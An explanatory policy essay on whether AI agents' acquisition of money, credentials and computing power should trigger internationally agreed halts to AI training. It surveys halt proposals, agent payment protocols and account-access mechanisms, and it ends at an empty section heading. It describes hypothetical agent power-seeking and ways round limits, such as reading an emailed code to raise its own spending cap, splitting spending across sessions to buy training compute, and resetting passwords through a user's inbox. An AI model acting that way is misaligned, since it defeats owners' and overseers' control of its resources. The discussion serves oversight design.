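# AI training halt triggers when commercial agents hold money, credentials and system access

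## Resource acquisition as a reason to halt AI training

A halt trigger is a condition in an agreement that, once met, requires the parties to stop specified AI training. Training is the computation that produces an AI model or makes it more capable. These agreements would bind countries, because a country that stopped alone would mostly just lose its lead to the next one. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023, but disagree about what should trigger a halt.

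Power-seeking is one candidate trigger for halting AI training. From the outside, an AI system that is gathering power does fairly ordinary things, such as getting money, computing time, an account or a password. For a long time, software did this only in special cases, such as trading programs, so a system that did it on its own initiative would have stood out. Since 2024, though, companies have sold AI systems that are deliberately given money, logins and access to computers, because an assistant that can't log in or pay can't finish much work.

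An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, browsing or making payments. Resource acquisition means an agent gaining money, computing power, accounts, credentials or access that it did not have before, with or without permission. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to use an account or system. An agent acquires a resource when its owner gives it a company card, and also when it copies a card number out of somebody's email. A grant is something a person or organisation deliberately gives an agent, such as the company card, along with any limits on its use.

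Triggers also differ in whether they depend on what an AI system can do (capability triggers) or what it has done (behaviour triggers). Suppose testers tell an agent in a sealed test environment to rent a server under a false name, and it succeeds. This meets a capability trigger for resource acquisition but not a behaviour trigger, because the agent followed an instruction and nothing happened outside the test.

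Capability triggers give earlier warning than behaviour triggers, but more false alarms. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Behaviour triggers give later warning because someone has to wait for the event and notice it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that governments must halt training before anyone has built a dangerous system, because once it exists they have to control its use as well as further training. However, Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. If so, a recorded act by a real agent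 may persuade governments to act when a test score would not.

### Why most goals favour gathering resources

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), before any AI system was able to gather resources, that such systems would tend to do so. He reasoned that every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. His example was a chess-playing robot. More computing power means better chess, so a capable enough robot has a reason to get more of it, from other people's machines if necessary, even if nobody designs the robot to be greedy. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

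An AI system can have a reason to acquire resources whatever its goal is. Let V(r) be the best result, judged by that goal, that the system can expect with resources r. If the system can leave an extra amount d unused, every plan that worked with r still works with r + d, so V(r + d) is at least as large as V(r). The system then has a reason to acquire d whenever V(r + d) − V(r) is larger than what it gives up to get d.

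Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Resource acquisition is one of these aims, along with self-preservation and keeping one's goals unchanged. He added that these aims do not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict.

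One objection is that an agent with a modest goal has little reason to acquire resources. An agent told to book one train ticket gains nothing from a second bank account, because V stops rising once the ticket is booked and any downside then outweighs the benefit. Bostrom replied that a system told to make exactly a million paperclips could still keep gathering resources to become more certain that it had counted correctly. His reply assumes a system that assigns no penalty to the extra checking and pursues its goal without limit. Whether present agents are anything like that is an empirical question that the algebra can't settle.

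A second difficulty, which matters more for anyone drafting a trigger, is that Omohundro's argument applies to harmless goals as much as to harmful ones. It gives a system reason to acquire resources by any route, and he noted that these include exploration and trade as well as theft and fraud. If the argument is right, we should expect nearly every capable agent to acquire resources, including the well-behaved ones, so resource acquisition is a rather poor sign that something is wrong with an agent.

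Resource acquisition probably looked like a warning sign because of an assumption that nobody needed to state. AI systems ordinarily acquired almost nothing, so any acquisition meant that something had gone wrong. In 2008 no one gave a chess program a bank account. A chess program with one would have been alarming because it would have had to get the account without its makers' knowledge.

### What would cause a halt under the main proposals

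Power-seeking entered international discussion through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and the signatories of its statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One of the five red lines in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), headed "Power Seeking", reads: "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence."

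This wording describes what a system does, whereas the statement's red lines on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is "able to" do. Crossing a red line doesn't itself halt anything. The signatories wanted countries to register large training runs and make access to global markets depend on meeting common standards, which would in effect prevent the development of systems that cross the lines.

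*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) builds on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and developers will delay deployment or development if necessary, so a halt is the fallback when safeguards are missing. The paper lists six tripwires, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber operations, one is cheap mass persuasion, and one is the automation of AI research.

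Karnofsky's list doesn't include resource acquisition, although one of his four risk domains, autonomy, covers AI models that earn or accumulate "significant resources" with no human involved. His tripwire for that domain is AI research. He says he dropped some candidates because another tripwire seemed a good proxy, but he doesn't name resource acquisition as one of them. His damage criterion may also explain the omission. He looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion, and an agent's ability to earn money or open accounts doesn't by itself threaten damage on that scale. His paper does discuss power-seeking, but as something developers need a plan to detect and counter.

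Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, government AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training computation, measured by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), in a training run. They would audit any model above the threshold during its development, and member states would have to pause it if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable, "whether due to loss of control, other malfunction risks, or malicious use". An agent's unauthorised acquisitions could surely count as evidence of loss of control, but the institutes would have to judge how much acquisition was enough. The computation threshold is also unsettled. The earlier treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

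Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose halting training without waiting for warning signs. Their draft agreement, included as an appendix to their paper with commentary on precedents, would be led by the United States and China. It would stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP as soon as it started and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban certain research so that better algorithms couldn't make up for the missing computation. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. They chose this ceiling because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They specify conditions for lifting the halt, such as a research field with years of success at making AI systems reliably pursue intended goals.

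The newest plan comes from Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier of AI". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his framework would let a government stop a particular training run. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and an agency that could block training as well as release. Amodei had considered limits on computing power in September, but now prefers capability thresholds, which would block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Parekh calls the result close to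 a licence to train.

| Proposal | What would stop training | Where power or resources come in |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | National rules against systems that cross a red line | Named: actions that "unduly increase" power and influence |
| Karnofsky | A listed capability arrives before its safeguards | Something the safeguards must detect |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Institutes judge a model above the compute threshold too risky | Possible evidence of loss of control |
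| Scher and colleagues | Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nowhere in the limits |
| Amodei | An agency finds capability ahead of safeguards | Possible evidence in loss-of-control tests |

None of these is in force as of early December 2026. One public database of AI policy documents marks the Beijing statement as "enacted", but the statement's signatories only propose red lines and have no power to bind anybody. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Amodei's plan is an outline for lawmakers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but Parekh points out that it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

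The existing measures are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight but creates no new regulatory requirements. One provision comes close to addressing resource acquisition by saying that companies should make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

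Companies have also delayed training without any trigger. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. Parekh writes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. No agreement required either company to do this, and none specifies when they must next delay training.

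### The missing baseline in "unduly"

Of the five proposals, only the Beijing statement treats power-seeking itself as the violation, and its red line depends on the word "unduly". Without that word, the sentence would forbid an agent to accept a login from its own user. But applying it requires knowing how much power is due to an AI system, and the statement gives no amount, date or comparison from which to work that out. It lacks a baseline, which is the level of resource acquisition that a trigger treats as ordinary.

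The signatories didn't present the wording as finished, and they asked for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. But they also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will stay within the lines. It is hard to see how a developer could prove the absence of undue acquisition when nobody has defined which acquisition is undue.

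"Unduly" could mean at least two things, "without permission" or "beyond what is normal". In March 2024 the two definitions would have given the same result in most cases, since few agents had permission to hold much of anything. The results differ more often once such permission is common. Agents that can pay are now an ordinary product, and a firm might give one a card with a high limit and tell it to rent whatever servers a project needs. If the agent rents a thousand, it has permission for every step, but the total may be far outside anything normal. Another agent might open one free email account, unasked, to get around a limit on sign-ups. That is a trivial amount, but the agent had no permission to take it. A drafter who picks one definition will miss one of these cases, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

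Permission is not a simple test either. The Beijing red line on self-improvement rules out systems that can copy or upgrade themselves without "explicit human approval" and help. A year later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) noted that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. A user who clicks "allow all" once and forgets about it has in some sense approved many actions, though perhaps not meaningfully.

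Other drafters have tied their comparisons to dates. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research can be met by a dramatic acceleration compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024, and his tripwire for advanced weapons refers to what a well-resourced team of top experts could do as of 2023. A reader in 2030 could still identify those baselines. Anthropic's early safety policy, which Karnofsky quotes, measured added risk against "today's baseline level of risk" from things like search engines and textbooks. Someone applying that sentence years later has to decide whether "today" means when the policy was written or when it is applied.

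### Shifting baselines

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly's one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, described what can happen when nobody decides. Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the size and make-up of the fish stocks at the start of its careers. The stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts, so its baseline is lower. Although every scientist correctly measures the decline over one working life, the profession loses track of the total decline and sets its recovery targets too low.

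Pauly deliberately used anecdotes as some of his evidence. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather, fishing for mackerel in the Kattegat between Denmark and Sweden, was annoyed by bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. Stock assessments tend to leave out stories like this. Pauly wanted scientists to find a way to use them because they preserve an earlier state that is missing from the official series.

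A similar drift could happen with AI agents. A reviewer who compares this year's permissions with last year's may find only a modest increase, such as a slightly higher spending limit or one more connected account. After several such reviews, agents might hold resources that would have alarmed the people who met in Beijing, though no reviewer would have seen an increase large enough to report.

The comparison is limited because a decline in tuna is a loss whether or not anyone remembers the earlier number, while an increase in agents' resources may not be. People grant agents resources because they find it useful, and paying an invoice on instruction is little evidence of whether an agent would also take money unasked. What counts as normal has therefore changed partly through forgetting of the kind Pauly described, and partly through a real change in what can be inferred from an acquisition.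 Keeping the baseline at its 2024 level would ignore the real change, but updating it to match current practice could also build in the forgetting.

A drafter therefore has to decide whether an agent's acquiring money, accounts and computing power is still a warning sign if people routinely give agents these things, and whether the threshold for a halt should change as that practice changes.

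## Recording what agents are allowed to spend

If "unduly" means "without permission", anyone applying a halt trigger has to find out what permission an agent had. Payment companies need the same information when a customer disputes a charge an agent made, because somebody has to show what the customer agreed to. Since 2025 they have published several protocols, or shared technical rules, for recording this, and anyone drafting a trigger can reuse much of that work.

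Agents pay in two main ways. An agent may charge a purchase to a person's card, in which case it never holds the money, or it may spend from a digital wallet, which holds a balance and in some products can also receive and send funds. Wallets matter more for a halt trigger because an agent can accumulate money in a wallet but not on a person's card.

### A card purchase, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. AP2 records what a user authorised in digitally signed mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers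 the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which authorises one specific purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses a $199 pair of sneakers as its example. If the user doesn't want to wait around for the shoes, the purchase goes like this:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy. The agent turns the request into draft mandates with conditions, such as which shoes are acceptable, which shops it may use and how much it may pay.
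2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the draft to the user, who approves it with, say, a fingerprint. The resulting open mandates include the agent's own cryptographic key, so other software can't use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes and fills a cart, and the merchant signs the cart to confirm its contents and price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that exact cart and signs them with its key.
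5. The credential provider, which is the company that supplies the means of payment, checks the closed payment mandate against the user's conditions. If they match, it issues a payment token, which stands in for the real card details.
6. The merchant checks the cart against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. Both return signed receipts.
7. If the user later disputes the charge, the companies can put the mandates and receipts together to show what each party saw.

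In the sample records, the open mandate lasts an hour, and the agent signs the closed one 19 seconds after the open one begins. A merchant that can't tell whether its goods meet the conditions can bring the user back to approve the purchase. When the user is present from the start, they approve the finished cart, so the agent doesn't need an open mandate.

An open payment mandate can limit the price range, the total budget, the payees, the card and the dates. It can also let the agent pay repeatedly, for example once a month up to twelve times. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* warns that the agent itself "is a potential attacker", so deterministic code, not a language model, has to make all the checks. This design is about as close as current products come to a permission record that doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

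AP2 still has gaps that matter for a halt. It allows the company that provides the agent to sign in the user's place, and a single company may play every role in the transaction. All the proof that an agent had permission could then come from the developer whose training a halt would stop. The specification also doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the mandates or how to retrieve them for a dispute, so an agreement would have to add its own rules on both. An agent that types a card number into an ordinary checkout page leaves no mandate. A missing mandate doesn't prove the agent lacked permission, because many legitimate purchases don't use AP2.

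### How the other card schemes differ

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, puts the spending limit in the payment token. VentureBeat reports that each token works only for specific merchants and amounts, and that users confirm every step. Because of this, there are no standing conditions to record. The record is therefore simpler than AP2's, but the agents it covers are less autonomous. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* says the company intends to move entirely to tokens from the card networks as these become supported.

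Visa runs its own scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, with Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay, and Mastercard has Agent Pay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Visa's protocol mainly helps merchants recognise an agent, so it deals more with identity than spending. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to an AP2 mandate because it links the cardholder, the instruction and the resulting purchase in one tamper-evident record. The networks can also enforce limits across many shops. Under a plan Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, and Visa would handle fraud detection and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

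A mandate is evidence of what the user wanted, but it doesn't determine who pays for a mistake. The Next Web's list of unresolved questions includes who takes the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing and how banks will treat fraud claims. A halt trigger can work without settling who pays, because it depends only on whether the purchase was within the authority the user granted.

ChatGPT Wallet, which opened on 13 November 2026, is the strictest of the current card products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, they review the items, the total and the card, then approve with a check such as Face ID. This creates a record of what they authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With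 Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The card network then supplies a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. Users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

OpenAI expects to loosen this. *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, says users should eventually be able to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Such permission would be much more like an open AP2 mandate. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) adds that some retailers ban AI agents from their platforms. An agent may therefore have its user's permission to buy something but not the retailer's, so a trigger that counts purchases "without permission" must specify whose permission is required.

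### Wallets that hold money

The most widely used wallet protocol is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after error code 402, "Payment Required", which early web designers reserved but hardly anyone used. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment works. An agent requests something from a server, such as data, and gets back a 402 message with a price. The agent signs an authorisation to pay, and a company acting as facilitator submits it to a blockchain, a public ledger, and covers the ledger's fee. Payment is usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar).

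The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, follows nearly the same steps but also accepts cards. Stripe's *MPP* sets minimum payments of 50 cents by card and one cent by stablecoin. The lower stablecoin minimum matters because agents often buy things for a fraction of what a card payment costs to process.

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet* describes two ways to connect a wallet to an agent, and the agent's permissions depend heavily on which is used. One uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Coinbase says this version lets the agent pay for x402 services but not add funds, send money to other addresses or change its own spending limits. The command-line version, Coinbase says, lets agents hold USDC, send it to others and trade it for other tokens. Agents can also earn money, and Coinbase suggests building paid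 services that other agents use. The Paypers reports that agents can spend, earn and trade without human approval of each transaction.

Coinbase also gives different descriptions of who controls the money. In its FAQ, it tells users of the MCP version, "You control your embedded wallet", but it lists a "Self-custody wallet controlled by the agent" among the features of the command-line version. Both versions have spending limits and keep the wallet's private key from the agent. Going by Coinbase's wording, a trigger that applies when "an agent controls a wallet" would cover the command-line version but not the MCP version.

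Whether a spending limit holds also depends on what else the agent can access. Circle, the company behind USDC, lets users cap an agent's spending per transaction, day, week and month, and emails a code to confirm any change. An agent with access to its user's inbox might be able to read that code and raise its own cap. A record of spending permissions therefore has to be kept with a record of which accounts the agent can use.

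### Buying computing power

Agents can already buy computing power with these wallets. Tempo's *Pay for compute and code execution* lists Modal, which rents out the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI work, among the services an agent can pay for through MPP. It also lists a service that runs code and another that sells containers, databases and web domains. The agent pays per run or per minute and needs no cloud account or credit card. The Paypers counted more than 100 services, including compute platforms, that had integrated MPP by its launch.

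If an agent can turn money into computing power without opening an account, a spending limit is also a computing limit, which merges two signs that a trigger might treat separately. An agent with L dollars, renting chips at p dollars an hour that each perform s operations a second, can buy at most 3,600 × s × L / p operations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $4 an hour. Then 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring training runs, would cost roughly $28,000, and their 10²⁴ ceiling would cost about $2.8 million.

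Those sums are far above Coinbase's example limits of 5 cents per payment and $5 per session. But a session limit doesn't cap total spending. An agent could reach the $28,000 by spending its full $5 in each of about 5,600 sessions. Finding a provider that would rent it enough chips at once for a training run would probably be harder. Even so, the case is a reason to record limits over a fixed period, such as Circle's monthly cap, and to add them up across all of one owner's agents.

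### Permissions from 2024 to 2026

The earliest products were for programmers. In late 2024 Stripe and Coinbase released toolkits for adding payments to agents, and Coinbase's current wallets build on its toolkit, AgentKit, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. After x402 was released in May 2025, a developer could put money in a wallet and let an agent spend it without anyone approving each payment.

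Consumers' agents got less freedom to spend, and later lost some of it. On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Users had to agree explicitly to each step, though Fortune (2025) said it was easy to imagine a later version that would buy things from a prompt alone. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) recounts that OpenAI quickly moved away from the feature and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way of finding and comparing products. Merchants had complained that the 4% fee was too expensive, according to Fortune (2026).

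Agents gained more ways to spend money during 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Stripe and Tempo launched MPP in March, with Visa writing the specification for card payments. The Visa partnership followed on 10 June. It aims to let agents eventually buy things without a manual checkout each time, but the companies gave no launch date. A day later, PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026) reported that Coinbase customers could connect an agent to their exchange account to trade and pay. Amazon's cloud business made agent payments generally available in August and has added budget and time controls, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

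Ag(payment) products differ widely, as two launches in the same week of November 2026 show. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026) reported that Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, had added wallet access that lets agents receive, transfer and spend funds. Two days later, ChatGPT Wallet opened to adult Pro subscribers in the US, with a person approving every purchase.

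Permissions haven't grown steadily. A baseline dated October 2025 would include buying things inside ChatGPT, one dated April 2026 would not, and one dated December 2026 would include it again under different rules. Permissions also differ between products. Agents in ChatGPT still need approval for every purchase, while agents with x402 wallets stopped needing it in 2025, so a reviewer who looked at only one of them would misjudge agents in general. A trigger that refers to "normal" permissions therefore has to specify both the date and the kind of product.

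### How much agents spend

Card companies don't publish a ledger of agents' purchases, but x402 payments are public. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis. By the third quarter of 2026, Base had carried over 138 million x402 payments, up from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025. More than 87% of the 138 million were below 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. This looks like an economy of busy agents buying data and computing power.

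Ling and colleagues looked at where the money went and found much less. They counted 136.7 million payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, about 32 cents each. They then traced which wallets shared a source of funds and checked whether each payment left its group of linked wallets.

| What the payment records show | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or money circulates in a closed loop | 21.2% |
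| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked group | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: money leaves any group they could identify | 15.0% |

The fictitious payments alone account for 54% of the value. That leaves at most $20.3 million that nobody can show to be manufactured, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name. Genuine spending lies between those two figures, which differ by a factor of about a hundred. The internal payments aren't necessarily fake, since a platform that manages many customers' agents might produce the same pattern. The usual tests for fraud don't help much, because honest agents are also automated and make thousands of identical tiny payments.

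Even the basic count of payments depends on the method. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base worth $639,049, about a twelfth as many payments as the other count and less than a sixtieth of the value. It covered 21 facilitators rather than 30, which may explain part of the gap.

The Chainalysis figures for faster spending don't settle whether the payments are genuine, since a script that moves its operator's money in circles would also spend it quickly. The low cost of inflating the payment count is a bigger problem for a trigger. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would take about $355,583 in ledger fees, which the facilitators pay anyway. If an agreement used a moving baseline indexed to the number of agent payments, a company could loosen the threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Actual permissions are harder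 to fake in this way, because a product either lets an agent send money or it doesn't.

### The permission record

A drafter can describe each product with six entries: whose money the agent spends, the spending limit, who approves a payment, whether the agent can keep funds, whether it can buy computing power, and how the owner revokes the agent's permission. Each record also needs a date and a product version. The table lists these entries for ChatGPT Wallet and both versions of Coinbase's Agentic Wallet as of late 2026.

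| | ChatGPT Wallet | Agentic Wallet, MCP version | Agentic Wallet, command-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money | The user's, on their card | The user's USDC | USDC from the user, plus anything the agent earns |
| Spending limit | The total the user approves for each purchase | User sets a maximum per payment and per session | Caps per transaction and per session |
| Who approves | The user, with a security check every time | Nobody, within the limits | Nobody, within the limits |
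| Can the agent keep funds? | No | The wallet holds a balance, but the agent can't send it elsewhere | Yes, and it can send or trade them |
| Can it buy computing power? | Possibly, if a seller accepts the token and the user approves | Yes, from sellers that accept x402 | Yes, from sellers that accept x402 |
| How the grant ends | User declines the next purchase | User lowers the limits or moves the money out | User lowers the caps, but can't recall what the agent has sent |

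The computing-power entry for ChatGPT Wallet may be the first to change. OpenAI describes the wallet as a payment method for agents in Codex, its coding product, and for its personal agents. Axios reported in June that the Visa arrangement could eventually let coding agents buy computing power.

The ownership entry is the hardest to fill in for the command-line wallet. If an agent sells a service to other agents and keeps the proceeds, the money legally belongs to somebody, presumably the agent's owner, but no one granted it in advance. Those earnings are new resources under the definition of resource acquisition used here, even though the product is working as intended. A record of grants can show that the owner allowed the agent to earn money, but not how much the owner expected it to accumulate, unless the owner also capped the balance.

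## Recording which accounts and systems agents may use

An agent with access to its user's inbox may be able to raise its own spending cap. It can often also reset the passwords to the user's other accounts, because many websites send reset links to that inbox. A record of which accounts and systems an agent may use is harder to keep than a payment record, because a payment leaves at least a charge with an amount and a payee, while a login may leave nothing that distinguishes the agent from its user.

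### Borrowed sessions, delegated tokens and agent accounts

The simplest way for an agent to access an account is to use a session the user has already logged in to. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats whatever sends the cookie as that person. An agent built into the browser can therefore act in any account the user has open without learning a password. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a browser agent that shares all of the user's cookies, passwords and stored data as "basically the user".

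The website's log would show the user's account and what looks like an ordinary browser. The user-agent string, a line of text in the log that states which browser is making the request, could reveal the agent, but only if the browser's maker chose to identify it there. Makers have put misleading names in these strings for years. Chrome's string, for example, includes Mozilla and Safari because some sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, sends the same string as Chrome.

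An outside inspector with only the website's log couldn't reliably tell the agent from the person. Unusually fast clicking might suggest an agent but wouldn't prove much. The agent's provider has better evidence. The law firm Cooley's note *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how Comet's agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If Perplexity keeps those exchanges, they show which steps the agent took. As with payment mandates, the company with the most to lose from a halt may hold the best evidence.

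A delegated token gives the agent less access than a password would and leaves a better record. OAuth 2.0, a standard published in 2012, sets out how a service issues one. The user logs in on the service's own page, so the agent never receives the password. The user then sees what the agent's developer is requesting, such as permission to read email but not send it. If the user agrees, the service issues a token that works only for those purposes, until it expires or the user withdraws it.

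An ordinary OAuth log can show the user, the application and the permitted purposes, but not necessarily which agent inside the application acted. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension published in 2020, can record this through delegation, in which the token has one entry for the user and another for the actor. The extension also allows impersonation, in which a service can't tell the software from the user. If Alice's scheduling agent delegates a job to a booking agent, the token can list Alice and both agents. An inspector could then tell the agents from Alice, as long as the service issues delegation tokens and keeps the actor entry in its log.

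Some newer designs also let each agent narrow a token's permissions, but not widen them, before passing it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such tokens and notes that the main industry protocols, including MCP, standardise only coarse permissions. For example, a token for reading email gives access to password-reset links as well as lunch invitations.

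An agent can also have its own account. The log then shows the agent's name beside each action, which makes inspection fairly easy, although it may not show who gave the instruction. This works only if whoever opened the account labelled it as an agent's, because an agent that signs up for free email under an invented name looks like any other customer.

A trigger that counted only accounts registered to agents would miss those an agent can use through a session someone else has logged in to. An agent in a browser might be able to act in fifty accounts without having one of its own. The record should therefore list every account and system an agent can reach, by any route.

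### Computer-use products, 2024 to 2026

Computer-use products let an agent operate software made for people by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Anthropic released the first from a major AI company on 22 October 2024, as a test feature for developers. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July 2025. In 2026 agents moved onto users' own computers, and some now run all the time.

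| Product at launch | What it could reach | What needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 | Whatever the developer put on the machine | Up to the developer; Anthropic advised human confirmation of consequential steps, such as payments |
| Operator, January 2025 | Websites, through a browser on OpenAI's servers | Orders and emails; the user typed in passwords and card details |
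| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Websites, a terminal for running code, and connected services such as Gmail | Purchases and other consequential actions |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Folders the user chose on their own computer, plus any connected services | Significant actions, such as deleting files |
| OpenClaw, widely used from January 2026 | Files, commands, browser and messaging apps on its owner's machine | Whatever the owner specified, possibly nothing |

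Anthropic's 2024 advice to developers is a useful reference point for a fixed baseline. The company advised them to run the agent with as few privileges as possible in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the real one), keep login details away from the agent, and limit which websites it could visit. It also steered the model away from creating social media accounts and registering web domains. So at that time the maker of the leading product thought an agent shouldn't normally have a login at all, although it left most of the enforcement to developers.

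OpenAI's Operator dropped that precaution within three months. The user took over the remote browser to log in, then handed it back, and the agent carried on in the logged-in session. Operator still refused tasks such as bank transfers and required the user to watch it on email sites. ChatGPT agent combined this browser with delegated tokens for connected services, so it could reach the same inbox by two routes, each leaving a different record.

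OpenClaw, an open-source project, went furthest in letting users choose which accounts and systems an agent may use. It runs continuously on its owner's computer or a rented server, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can check on a task without being prompted. No intermediary company has to approve what it connects to. Someone compiling a record of deployment norms can look up OpenClaw's capabilities, but would have to ask each owner what they permit it to do.

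*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse, Meta's assistant from September 2026, appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage and the agent uses them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate. A halt trigger should depend on whether an agent can use a credential, since it can do the same things in an account whether or not it can read the password. Hiding the password still helps, because the agent can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

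The range of access on offer grew between late 2024 and early 2026, though the products did not move steadily towards fewer approvals. Cowork in 2026 could reach only the folders a user picked, while Operator a year earlier could open almost any website. In late 2024, cautious and careless developers alike were experimenting with a test feature. By early 2026, one ordinary user might have an agent confined to a single folder, while another might have one running day and night with access to everything on the machine.

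### Identity standards and drafts

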